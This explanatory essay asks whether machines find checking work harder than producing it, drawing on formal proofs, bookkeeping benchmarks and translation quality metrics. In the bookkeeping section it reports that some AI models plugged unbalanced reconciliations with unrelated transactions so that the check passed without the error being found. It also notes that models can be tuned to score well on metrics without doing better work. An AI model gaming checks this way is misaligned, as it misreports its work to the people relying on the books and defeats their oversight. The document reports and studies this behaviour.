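The guarantee does not rule out all bugs in these libraries. It covers 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out. Programs that use a library in ways that none of the tests do are not covered. The proofs also rule out only crashes, so an image library that never crashed but turned every photograph into a black rectangle would pass.

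That modesty made the project possible at such a scale. Practically everyone wants software not to crash, so the project could use much the same specification for every library, without anyone having to work out what each library was for.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Suppose a company wants a proof that its program sorts a list of payments by date. Somebody writes the specification "no payment in the output comes before one with an earlier date". A program that throws away all the payments and returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same payments as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because it has no other record of what the company wanted.

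Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in that work being difficult. But their example is fair. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude write a formal model of an existing program and used it to find and fix real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about such a model applies only to the model and its specification, so someone must still establish that the model behaves like the program.

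Even experts working with a cooperative AI can get specifications wrong. The company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a design called VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the trusted base, the part that the proof checker takes for granted, had made one theorem weaker than the VEIL paper's claim, although Claude had proved the stronger version internally. The staff found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the formal statements easier for people to review. The whole effort took one to two times as long as writing the paper.

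There may also be no single right specification. Alperen Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that hearing a system is verified gives him little confidence in it. He has argued elsewhere that two people testing the same system would be unlikely to choose exactly the same tests, because what they check depends on what they care about.

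In these cases, the hard part that remains is supplying the missing information described in the first explanation. AI systems can already help people do this by translating a formal statement back into plain English or suggesting unusual cases, such as the empty list. They can do more when people have recorded what they want. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the format's official specification, which engineers had published in 1996. Few companies have such a precise specification for their refund policy, so someone who knows what the company wants has to write it down, or at least recognise a correct version when an AI system proposes one.

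## Are machines worse at reconciling accounts than at recording them?

Bookkeepers have had a precise specification since at least 1494, when the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli described double entry in a printed book. Every transaction goes into at least two accounts, and the debits must equal the credits. When a company pays a supplier $500, the bookkeeper debits the supplier's account, because the company owes less, and credits the cash account, because the company has less money. Accounting software checks this instantly and rejects any entry whose debits and credits differ.

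Many wrong answers can satisfy the rule, just as an empty list could satisfy the sorting specification. That is why bookkeepers also reconcile the ledger with outside records. If checking is harder to mechanise than producing, machines should be clearly worse at reconciling accounts than at recording transactions. Recent tests of AI models don't show this gap, although they do show models mistaking figures that agree for figures that are correct.

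### What a balanced ledger can hide

Suppose a company has $10,000 in the bank and pays a supplier $1,540. The clerk swaps two digits and enters $1,450 on both sides. The debits still equal the credits, so the ledger balances, but it shows $8,550 in cash. Only the bank statement, which shows $8,460, reveals the $90 difference.

Finding the difference takes one subtraction, but explaining it can take much longer. The $90 could be an unrecorded bank charge, or a customer's cheque that the clerk has recorded but nobody has deposited yet. Experienced bookkeepers would also check early for swapped digits, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 90 is one.

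Accounting textbooks list several kinds of error that leave the ledger balanced:

| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on both sides | $1,540 entered as $1,450 | Bank statement |
| Missing transaction | Nobody enters a supplier's bill | Supplier's statement |
| Duplicate | A clerk enters the same bill twice | Supplier's statement |
| Wrong customer or supplier | Smith's payment goes to Smyth's account | A complaint from Smith |
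| Wrong kind of account | A new van entered as a repair | The invoice, and a rule about what counts as an asset |
| Reversed sides | A customer's payment entered as a refund | Bank statement |
| Errors that cancel out | In handwritten books, sales and expenses both $200 too high | The original documents |
| False transaction | A bill for goods that never existed | Delivery record |

Reconciling the books with the bank statement would not catch the van or the false bill, because the money did leave the account, so a clerk can match every line of the statement and still have badly wrong books.

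### Adding machines, bank feeds and Ford's invoices

Machines were helping to check accounts before they took over all the recording. William Burroughs patented an adding machine in 1888, when clerks still wrote their entries by hand and would do so for decades. Bookkeepers add up columns both to produce totals and to test whether debits equal credits, so one of the first machines in the office was partly a checking machine. Computers started posting transactions in the 1950s, when Bank of America developed a system that read account numbers printed on cheques in magnetic ink.

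Matching invoices to orders and deliveries came next, as in the federal payment system that JFMIP described. The best-known private example is Ford. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes its North American accounts payable department, where more than 500 people spent most of their time on purchases whose order, delivery record and invoice disagreed. Ford stopped using invoices. A clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a database of orders. The clerk sent back deliveries that didn't match, and the computer paid suppliers for those that did. Ford went from comparing 14 items of data per purchase to three, and cut the department's staff by about 75%.

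Ford used its power to reject deliveries, so fewer discrepancies reached the clerks. This greatly reduced human checking without requiring a more sophisticated checking program.

Accounting software now also imports transactions directly from banks through a "bank feed". The software looks for a ledger entry with the same amount and a similar date, and a clerk confirms the match. If none exists, the software can create one from the bank's data. Nobody types the amount, so the $90 mistake can't happen. But the new entry is a copy of the bank's record, so comparing the two proves very little. If the company paid the supplier too much, the ledger and the bank will agree on the wrong amount.

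Software companies now sell AI agents for both recording and reconciling accounts. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of 200 business agents. One prepares journal entries, the individual records in a ledger, and supposedly makes hands-off processing 70% faster. Another proposes matches for unexplained items and supposedly cuts manual matching by 80%. These are product descriptions, not measurements, but they contain no sign that matching is harder to automate than recording.

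### Accountants who use AI close sooner

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants' use of generative AI by surveying 277 accountants and analysing task-level data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting tools (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*).

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length, dates the surveys to November 2024 and March 2025. Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. The heaviest users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or roughly 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and quality assurance. AI users also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of the usual three.

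The bottleneck explanation predicts the shift from data entry to quality assurance. The faster close is harder to interpret because closing consists largely of reconciling and reviewing. The accountants may have done those checks faster with AI, started them sooner because the data entry was done, or checked less.

None of these comparisons shows that AI caused the difference. A well-run firm may both adopt new software early and close its books promptly. Choi and Xie acknowledged this problem in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the public registration of their planned experiment, noting that the firms in their data had chosen to use AI. The registration describes assigning accountants by coin toss to work with or without AI. In a pilot, those with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that AI itself improved recording, but it doesn't establish that AI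 speeds up the close or improves reconciliation.

The study's main measure of quality in the field is also weak. Firms using AI sorted their transactions into 12% more accounts, for instance by separating bonuses from other payroll costs. More detail makes the books more useful if the categories are right, but a bookkeeper can choose a very specific account that is wrong.

The software gave each suggestion a confidence score. Murray reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. But seniority did not fully prevent overreliance on the software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes a more general finding that accountants tended to follow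 the AI even on uncertain transactions.

More experienced accountants used AI somewhat more for categorising transactions and somewhat less for accruals, which record a cost or income in the month it belongs to even if the money moves later. A clerk can often categorise a payment from its description, but an accrual may depend on a contract or on unbilled work. Both are recording tasks, so the experienced accountants seem to have divided tasks by how much judgement they required rather than by whether they involved recording or checking.

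In a less encouraging survey, reported in Accountancy Age's *AI isn’t replacing accountants… it’s creating more work* (2026), two-fifths of accountants said they lost between four and ten hours a week correcting the mistakes of public tools such as ChatGPT. Those corrections alone would use up the 3.5 hours that Choi and Xie's heaviest users saved on data entry. The article quotes an executive at Dext, which sells specialist accounting software and benefits if accountants distrust general chatbots. People also find it hard to remember accurately how long they spent fixing mistakes.

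### Recording and reconciling in APEX-Accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models on both recording and reconciling accounts. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. The tasks fall into four categories, including variance analysis, which means explaining why figures differ from the budget or from earlier months. A model gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself. The main score is the share of the experts' yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets, averaged over three attempts.

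| Model | Reconciliation (61 tasks) | Data entry (26) | Variance analysis (28) | Schedules and accruals (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 57.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 52.4% | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 46.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |

Seven of the nine models, including the best one, did better on reconciliation than on data entry. This counts against the simple claim that checking is harder for machines. The models scored lowest on schedules and accruals, which mostly involve producing figures.

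The differences between reconciliation and data entry are small, however. With only 26 data-entry tasks, a single model's scores on the two kinds of work would have to differ by roughly ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Task selection is a bigger problem. The benchmark began with 599 candidate tasks, but models did too well on them, so only the companies with the hardest tasks were kept. The remaining data-entry tasks are therefore unusually difficult, much harder than posting an ordinary electricity bill. The results show that hard recording is about as difficult for these models as hard reconciliation, but not how the two compare in everyday work.

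A model can also earn points on a reconciliation task without finding the error. In one published example, a law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers working on a client's case and recorded it as an ordinary expense instead of an advance to be recovered from the client. Like the van entered as a repair, the payment was in the wrong category. The list of client advances and the corresponding ledger account both showed zero. The AI model Muse Spark 1.1 confirmed that they matched, found a minor labelling mistake and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. It missed the error the task was about but still met 11 of the 24 criteria.

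In a sample of low-scoring attempts by the three best models, between 59% and 79% of the failures were errors of reasoning rather than problems with documents. Claude Fable 5, for example, had the right document, a programme director's report, but treated it as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

The models were also unreliable. Each attempted every task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right all eight times. Claude Fable 5 got everything right in 9.5% of single attempts. If its chance of success had been 9.5% on every task, it would have got about 55% of the tasks right at least once in eight attempts, but it managed only 20%. Its failures were concentrated on the same tasks, so running it again would be a poor way to correct them. It also failed at least once on most of the tasks it sometimes got right, so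 a supervisor couldn't safely rely on an earlier success and stop checking.

The benchmark also provides an incidental test of checking, because a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, graded all the answers. Its grades agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. It passed 3.2% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.6% of those they had passed. When the same model attempted the tasks itself, it met only 37.1% of the criteria by its own grading.

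A judge that is mediocre at bookkeeping can still be excellent at marking it, provided an expert has written down the answers. One criterion in the law firm example states that the misclassified fees come to $23,500, so the judge only had to check whether the answer contained that figure. A bookkeeper at a real law firm has no list of answers and must reconcile the accounts to find them.

Newer models score higher. By November 2026 the top score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* was 71.5%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. The leaderboard now uses 100 tasks and averages four attempts, so part of the rise since July could come from the change in method. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Mercor also advertises training data written by experts, and *Introducing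 the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) mentions that its partner Ramp has an AI platform for accountants. Both companies therefore have an interest in a benchmark that shows models improving but still needing help.

### Making the books balance

In 2025 the company Penrose published AccountingBench, which had AI models close a real software company's books month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the models became less accurate over time. Each month's books start from the previous month's balances, so an early mistake carries forward. Penrose also found that when a bank reconciliation didn't balance, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference, which let them pass the check without finding the error.

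Those models are now old, but in *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same problem under controlled conditions. They generated bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for invented businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries, work out the balance sheet and say whether any of the documents contradicted each other. The best of the six models, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right.

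Several models were much better at writing entries than at producing balance sheets. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was right 6.7% of the time, but when a program calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, it was right 47.3% of the time. The model was recording many transactions correctly and then adding them up wrongly.

Three models then received feedback from the ledger program. For example, if a model had reported current assets of $48,500 but its own entries implied $51,300, the program flagged the difference without revealing the right answer. The model could then revise its answer once. This consistency check raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points.

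But the feedback also made the models worse at identifying contradictions. Some bundles contained documents that could not all be true, for instance because a company had charged no sales tax, relying on an expired exemption certificate. The right response was to report the conflict instead of producing a balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate at which models correctly identified contradictions fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop for Haiku is too large to dismiss, but this part of the test used only 23 bundles, so the drop for Qwen amounts to four of them, and the researchers could not rule out chance for Gemini.

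The likely reason is that the feedback covered only whether the totals agreed. A model that had missed a contradiction on its first attempt received a list of differences to remove, but nothing that prompted it to check the documents for conflicts. Human bookkeepers who want to finish work can also be tempted to "plug" a small difference with an invented entry. An organisation could reduce the problem by having the software test the documents for conflicts before requesting a balance sheet.

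Without the feedback, the six models noticed that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts at contradictory bundles (80%), and correctly identified the type of contradiction in 72%. They did very well when a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its own transactions (98%) and badly when a company claimed back tax that its documents didn't support (23%). They missed simple arithmetic errors as well as errors that needed judgement, correctly identifying only 60% of the cases in which an invoice's own total was wrong. A program of a few lines would catch every one of those, so it would be sensible to use one to check the sums and a language model to check the contracts.

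The 80% figure comes only from bundles that contained a contradiction, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A model that flagged every bundle would have scored 100%. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) took the financial statements of 43 large American companies, altered one figure in some copies, and asked models whether the numbers were consistent. The test involves no production. In nine of fourteen runs, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the unaltered statements as wrong. An accountant using one of these models would have to recheck nearly every statement.

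Yet one run caught every error with no false alarms. When Panda rounded the figures, as published accounts usually do, the same model still raised no false alarms but caught only 79% of the errors. Results varied so much between runs that it is hard to call machines in general good or bad at this kind of check. The instructions, which listed relationships between the figures to examine, may also have caused part of the trouble. A model may have assumed that two numbers had to match when a line omitted from the statement explained the difference.

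### Jobs that mix both kinds of work

Employment figures seem at first to support the idea that recording work disappears while checking work remains. The US had about 1.8 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2012 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to editions of the government's occupational handbook. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue because software lets fewer people do the same amount of work. The number of accountants and auditors, who do more of the reviewing, rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024. Their median pay in 2025 was $83,680 a year, compared with $50,670 for clerks.

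But production and checking are common in both occupations. A "full-charge" bookkeeper keeps an organisation's entire books, from entering bills to reconciling the bank account. Auditing clerks, who are in the same statistical group, check other people's figures and may correct small errors. Accountants prepare tax returns and financial reports as well as examining them. If software took over all bank reconciliation, the number of clerks would fall, and the statistics would look the same as if it had taken over data entry.

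Audit firms offer a cleaner test, because checking accounts is their main business. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used the CVs of more than 310,000 employees at 36 large audit firms to measure how much each firm had invested in staff with AI skills. When a firm had invested one standard deviation more (a typical difference between firms), its clients were 5% less likely to have to correct their published accounts later. The firm also employed 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

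On this evidence, machines have reduced the number of people who check accounts without making the checking worse. The data are from before audit firms had modern language models, so the effect could be larger now. However, the firms that invested most in AI may have differed in other ways. Corrected accounts are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they include only the errors that somebody found. Kelvin Law and Michael Shen later studied individual audit offices in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* and did not find that AI reduced the demand for auditors. An office that audits more cheaply may need just as many people because it wins more clients or examines more of each client's transactions.

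Even a single task can be hard to classify, because it may involve both checking and recording. Before entering a supplier's bill, a careful clerk checks whether somebody has already entered it. Reconciling the bank account in the $90 example ends with recording a new entry that corrects the old one, and APEX-Accounting's definition of reconciliation includes correcting discrepancies as well as finding them. To learn which half of the work machines are taking over, researchers would have to log what bookkeepers do minute by minute, and count the search for the $90 separately from the entry that fixes it.

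## Is checking a translation still cheaper than producing one?

Translation researchers use software that records every keystroke and pause while a professional corrects a machine draft. They still can't neatly divide the time between checking and producing, because a translator may read a sentence, spot a mistake and rewrite it within seconds.

A machine draft costs almost nothing, so paying someone to check it is now by far the larger expense. Customers want to know whether correcting a draft takes less work than translating from scratch, and whether a program could also do the checking.

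### From machine draft to release

Suppose a German contract renews for a year unless one side cancels it, and the machine translates this as "The contract renews for one year if either party cancels it." The post-editor checks the translation against the German, notices that the condition is reversed, and then produces a correction by changing "if" to "unless". If a machine-translated sentence is too poor to fix, she deletes it and translates the German herself. A second person, the reviser, compares the finished translation with the German and corrects what she missed. A project manager then confirms that the job meets the client's instructions and releases the text.

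The number of human checkers therefore depends on whether post-editors count as checkers. Suppose an agency with ten translators and three revisers switches to machine drafts, and all ten translators become post-editors. The agency still has three checkers if post-editors don't count. If they do, it has thirteen, which looks like a large increase in checking even though the same thirteen people are still handling the texts.

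ISO 17100, the translation standard that requires revision by a second person, doesn't cover post-edited machine translation. A separate standard from 2017, ISO 18587, covers "full" post-editing, which aims for a result comparable to a human translation. Post-editors need much the same qualifications as translators, such as a degree in translation or five years' full-time experience, but the standard doesn't require a second person to revise their work. A company that switches to post-editing can therefore replace a translator and a reviser with one post-editor, who in effect revises the machine's translation, and still comply with a standard.

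### Post-editing, demand and pay

Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* (2025) summarises an RWS survey of nearly 2,000 people in the translation industry. Of all respondents, 60% used machine translation, and among translation companies 80% did. Between 90% and 98% of those who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing. RWS sells both translation software and human translation, so it benefits from the conclusion that customers need both. The figures don't show how much machine output people correct, because a company that post-edits one job in ten counts the same as one that post-edits everything.

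Developers of automatic systems have the opposite interest. The proceedings of the *26th Annual Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* describe AIDA Agents, a platform on which language models translate a text, rate the result, post-edit it and rate it again. Its developers report that 70% to 98% of segments (usually sentences or paragraphs) in an industrial test were ready to publish without human post-editing. Even at 98%, about ten segments in a 500-segment contract would need correction, and somebody would have to find them.

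In the RWS survey, 43% of freelancers and translation companies reported fewer requests from customers. But about three-quarters of respondents inside companies and public bodies said their own demand for translation was stable or growing. Slator concludes that AI reorganised demand instead of reducing it. That may be true of demand for translations, but demand for translators can still fall if customers send more of the work to machines. According to Slator's own market figures, cited in the same article, traditional language services shrank by 2% while language technology companies grew by 12%.

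The evidence on pay is weaker. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. The union's translators mostly work on books, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

Agencies usually pay by the word, and less for post-editing than for translation, but the lower price is weak evidence that checking takes less work. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, which makes $50. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, she needs to finish 833 words an hour to earn the same. If she manages only 650, she earns $39. The customer pays 40% less per word, but she spends only 23% less time per word, and the rest of the saving comes out of her hourly income.

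### Thirty translators and thirteen engines

In 2021, the translation software company Memsource and Charles University in Prague measured how long professionals spent post-editing draft translations and then reviewing the results. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, 30 professional English-to-Czech translators and reviewers worked on news, leases, technical documentation and other texts. The drafts came from 13 machine translation engines. For comparison, some texts had no draft, and others used an existing human translation as the draft. Software recorded the time people spent typing and thinking in both stages.

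Correcting the human translations took the least time. But translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing, contrary to earlier research, though the measured times were noisy and the study may have missed a real difference. Better engines shortened the work only slightly, and the researchers advised companies not to expect much time savings from small gains in automatic quality scores. Drafts are much better now, which should favour post-editing, but the study shows that a usable draft doesn't guarantee a large saving.

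Some of the texts the reviewers received were raw machine output, with no post-editing. The reviewers didn't change these far more than the post-edited texts, although the researchers had expected them to. Either the post-editors had achieved little, or the reviewers had overlooked mistakes that post-editors would have fixed. Aleš Tamchyna of Memsource suspected that the reviewers had expected the translations to be correct. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting errors and seeing who catches them.

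### Highlighting the likely errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether highlighting suspicious words helps post-editors. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or a changed number, in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 professionals who took part, 24 did the main task, each correcting the same 64 social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Each of the study's four conditions had a fast, an average and a slow translator for each language.

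| Highlights | Where they came from | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 14% |
| Human | Words that at least two of three other professionals had changed | 12% | 10% |
| Uncertainty | Words the translation model was unsure of | 13% | 11% |
| Trained | xCOMET, a program trained on errors marked by people | 16% | 9% |

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. On the biomedical abstracts, two-thirds of translators were slower with highlights than without, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, some by a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators stop to look up highlighted medical terms, whereas they can fix clumsy style quickly.

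The Italian translators who saw automatic highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while the Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less than those who didn't. With only three translators per condition in each language, part of the difference could be personal style. The highlights weren't arbitrary, though, because even translators who couldn't see them were about two to three and a half times as likely to change the highlighted passages as the rest of the text.

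Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each condition offered only 39 chances per language to catch one. Most of these translators still said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Even the highlights based on other professionals' corrections covered only about half of what the translators changed. Professionals often disagree about which words need changing, which limits the measured accuracy of any program that predicts their corrections.

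The study also tested whether a program, xCOMET, could measure the value of post-editing. Human annotators found that the post-editors had greatly improved the translations, but xCOMET's scores showed no improvement in the biomedical texts. A company that relied on those scores might conclude that its post-editors weren't worth paying for.

### Fewer errors, almost as much reading

Suppose it takes 20 seconds to compare a sentence with its source and another 60 to correct a bad one. If 200 of 500 sentences are wrong, post-editing takes about six hours. If a better machine gets all but ten right, post-editing still takes about three hours, because somebody has to read all 500. The time per corrected error rises from under two minutes to nearly eighteen. Reading rises from 45% of the work to 94%, so post-editing goes from a mix of producing and checking to almost all checking.

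Machine translation hasn't reached that point for everyday texts. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) analysed 5,000 translations by the company's previous model and found an accuracy problem in 56% of them and an omission or addition in 21%. Tencent reports that its new model reduces these shares by 43% and 74%, which would leave about 32% and 6%. An automatic judge found these errors, and many may be minor. Omissions are especially hard for checkers to catch because a translation can read well with a sentence missing, so they have to compare it with the source.

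People probably also miss a larger share of the errors when a draft is nearly perfect, but neither experiment tested this. Researchers could test it by planting the same errors in a rough draft and a polished one and giving the drafts to similar translators.

### Scoring a translation automatically

Quality estimation programs score a translation by comparing it with the source text. Other automatic metrics also use a reference, a translation of the same text that serves as the model answer. One of the simplest, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the translation and the reference have in common.

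Researchers test these programs against human annotation (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). In the MQM scheme, professional translators mark each error. A minor error usually adds one point to a sentence's score and a major error adds five, so lower scores are better. In the newer ESA scheme, expert raters mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

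Google's MetricX-25 is better at ranking translation systems than at judging individual translations. In tests on 2024 data, the version that works without a reference translation agreed with annotators on which of two translations of a segment was better, or whether they tied, 55% of the time for English to German and 69% for English to Spanish. On a different measure that compares whole systems, it scored 85% and 78% for the same language pairs.

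Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a program picks the better system's translation for 57% of sentences, and its mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 sentences, it will almost certainly pick the better system's translations more often than the other's. A developer choosing between systems can therefore use a program that would be nearly useless to an agency deciding whether to release a particular translated contract.

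Programs trained to score translations also have the most trouble with good ones. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, trained one on human annotations of Chinese-to-English translations. Across all translations, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human scores, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. Among the translations that people had rated best, more than half of the total, the correlation was 0.02. Correlations shrink when the items are similar, but a fall to almost zero means the program could separate bad translations from decent ones but could not tell which of the decent ones were excellent. As machine translation improves, more of its output falls into the range where such programs are weakest.

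These programs are old by the standards of AI, and newer ones do better. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs contests for automatic checkers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models ranked translation systems well, but older metrics using a reference translation beat them on individual segments. All the entrants struggled to find errors without raising false alarms, and to correct them without rewriting more than necessary.

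The 2026 results, which the Tencent team reproduces in its report, look different. The contest measured how closely the differences between a checker's scores for competing translations of a segment matched the differences between people's scores, again with 1 as the maximum. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.74 without a reference, compared with 0.61 for COMET22, an older metric that used one, and 0.43 for a 2022 quality estimation program. But the references may have been less useful than before because, according to WMT's 2026 task description, they were machine translations that people had post-edited or that programs had selected.

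Tencent also compared its automatic judge with ten professional annotators on 651 pairs of Chinese and English translations. Experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to decide which translation in each pair was better. The judge's choice matched theirs 60% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 55%. Tencent has an interest in promoting its judge, but the comparison may have favoured the annotators, since their scores contributed to the experts' choice.

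Translation therefore fits better than bookkeeping with the view that checking is harder to automate than producing. Machines could write good translations well before programs could reliably identify which ones were good. But individual people also struggle to make fine distinctions between good translations, so a machine that is barely better than chance at this isn't necessarily worse than the person it would replace. Any competent reviser who noticed the reversed condition in the contract, however, would call it wrong.

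### When the machine beats the reference

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at how WMT's professional annotators had scored human reference translations alongside machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024, when the references ranked between second and ninth. Across the three years, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

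A reference translation that helps find a poor machine's errors can become misleading as machines improve. Suppose each sentence has only one right translation and the reference has it 80% of the time. A machine that is right 60% of the time will differ from the reference on about half the sentences, and it will be wrong in most of those cases. A machine that is right 95% of the time will differ on about a quarter, but it will be right in roughly four-fifths of those. Most disagreements now come from errors in the reference, so someone has to check which of the two translations is wrong.

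Kim and colleagues then tested how much bad references distort the scores. They took 705 segments for each of three language pairs and damaged the references in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing a statement or replacing one person's name with another's. They scored the same machine translation against the clean reference and the damaged one, and counted it as a failure if the damage raised the score.

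Most kinds of damage rarely raised a metric's score, but changed names raised the chrF score for 98% of segments. Two of the strongest trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24, failed on 27% and 23% of segments. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using references with changed names, up to eight of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

The chrF result is suspicious, however. Putting the wrong name in a reference should reduce the characters it shares with a correct translation, but scores rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. A language model produced the altered references, which may have resembled the machine translations in other ways. If so, the test exaggerates how badly metrics handle wrong names.

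A smaller test used errors that human translators had made. Two people had translated the same English texts into German, so Kim and colleagues scored one set of translations using the other as references. When the references contained errors, chrF's correlation with human judgement fell from 0.14 to −0.16, while MetricX-24's barely changed, going from 0.26 to 0.24. xCOMET's fell too, but no more than that of a similar program that used no reference, so those segments were probably harder to judge. Real errors in references therefore seem to harm good modern metrics much less than the artificial ones suggest.

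Human translators haven't fallen behind everywhere either. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that translations people wrote from scratch came first in WMT's 2026 evaluation. Machine translations edited by people came eighth when the average gave each segment equal weight and second when it gave each document equal weight. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs in that analysis. Many of the texts came with videos or screenshots, which annotators used when judging the translations. Whether a human translation is the best available standard now depends on who wrote it, in which language and for what kind of text.

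### Fluent Russian in place of Kazakh

WMT had no human translations for ten of the 16 language pairs, so Kanojia and colleagues built "pseudo-references", machine translations that serve as the reference answers. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various instructions, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Three quality estimation programs scored the candidates, and a selection program kept the candidate with the best combined ranking from two of those three programs.

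The researchers ran a simple language identification program, which flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms in which the program misidentified Indonesian as Malay, but the other 145 were real errors. Of 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and many that should have been in Belarusian were in Ukrainian. In one case, all three quality estimation programs gave a fluent Russian translation a better score than any Kazakh one, although anyone who could read Kazakh would have rejected it at a glance.

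Choosing candidates that resembled the others reduced the count from 154 to 87 but didn't solve the problem, because several models had made the same mistake and the method favoured translations that agreed. Kanojia and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 post-edit the chosen translations. On its first attempt, it rewrote 99.5% of the documents, though most needed little correction, and still left 21 that the program identified as in the wrong language.

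A penalty for the wrong language worked better. The researchers measured how many standard deviations each candidate's score was above the average for that document. If the language program classified a candidate as being in the wrong language, they subtracted 3 × *p*, where *p* was the program's confidence from zero to one. The Russian translation started at 0.82, ahead of the best Kazakh one at 0.71. The program classified it as Russian with a confidence of 1, so its score fell to 0.82 − 3 = −2.18 and the Kazakh translation won. With this penalty, the program detected no wrong-language translations among the final choices.

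Machines can completely take over an easy check like this one, but somebody first had to realise that it was missing. A small program with one narrow task succeeded where large trained checkers had failed, much as a few lines of code would catch the wrong invoice totals that language models overlooked.

Only human scoring revealed a remaining problem with the corrected selections. When WMT released its human scores, the pseudo-references from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were within about two points, out of 100, of the strongest systems. But for about a third of the segments, the selection program had chosen a translation from a smaller open model, usually one specialised in translation, and these translations were 14 to 17 points behind. The researchers had warned that developers may tune translation models on the same kinds of metrics later used to evaluate them. A model can then learn to score well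 on a metric without translating any better.

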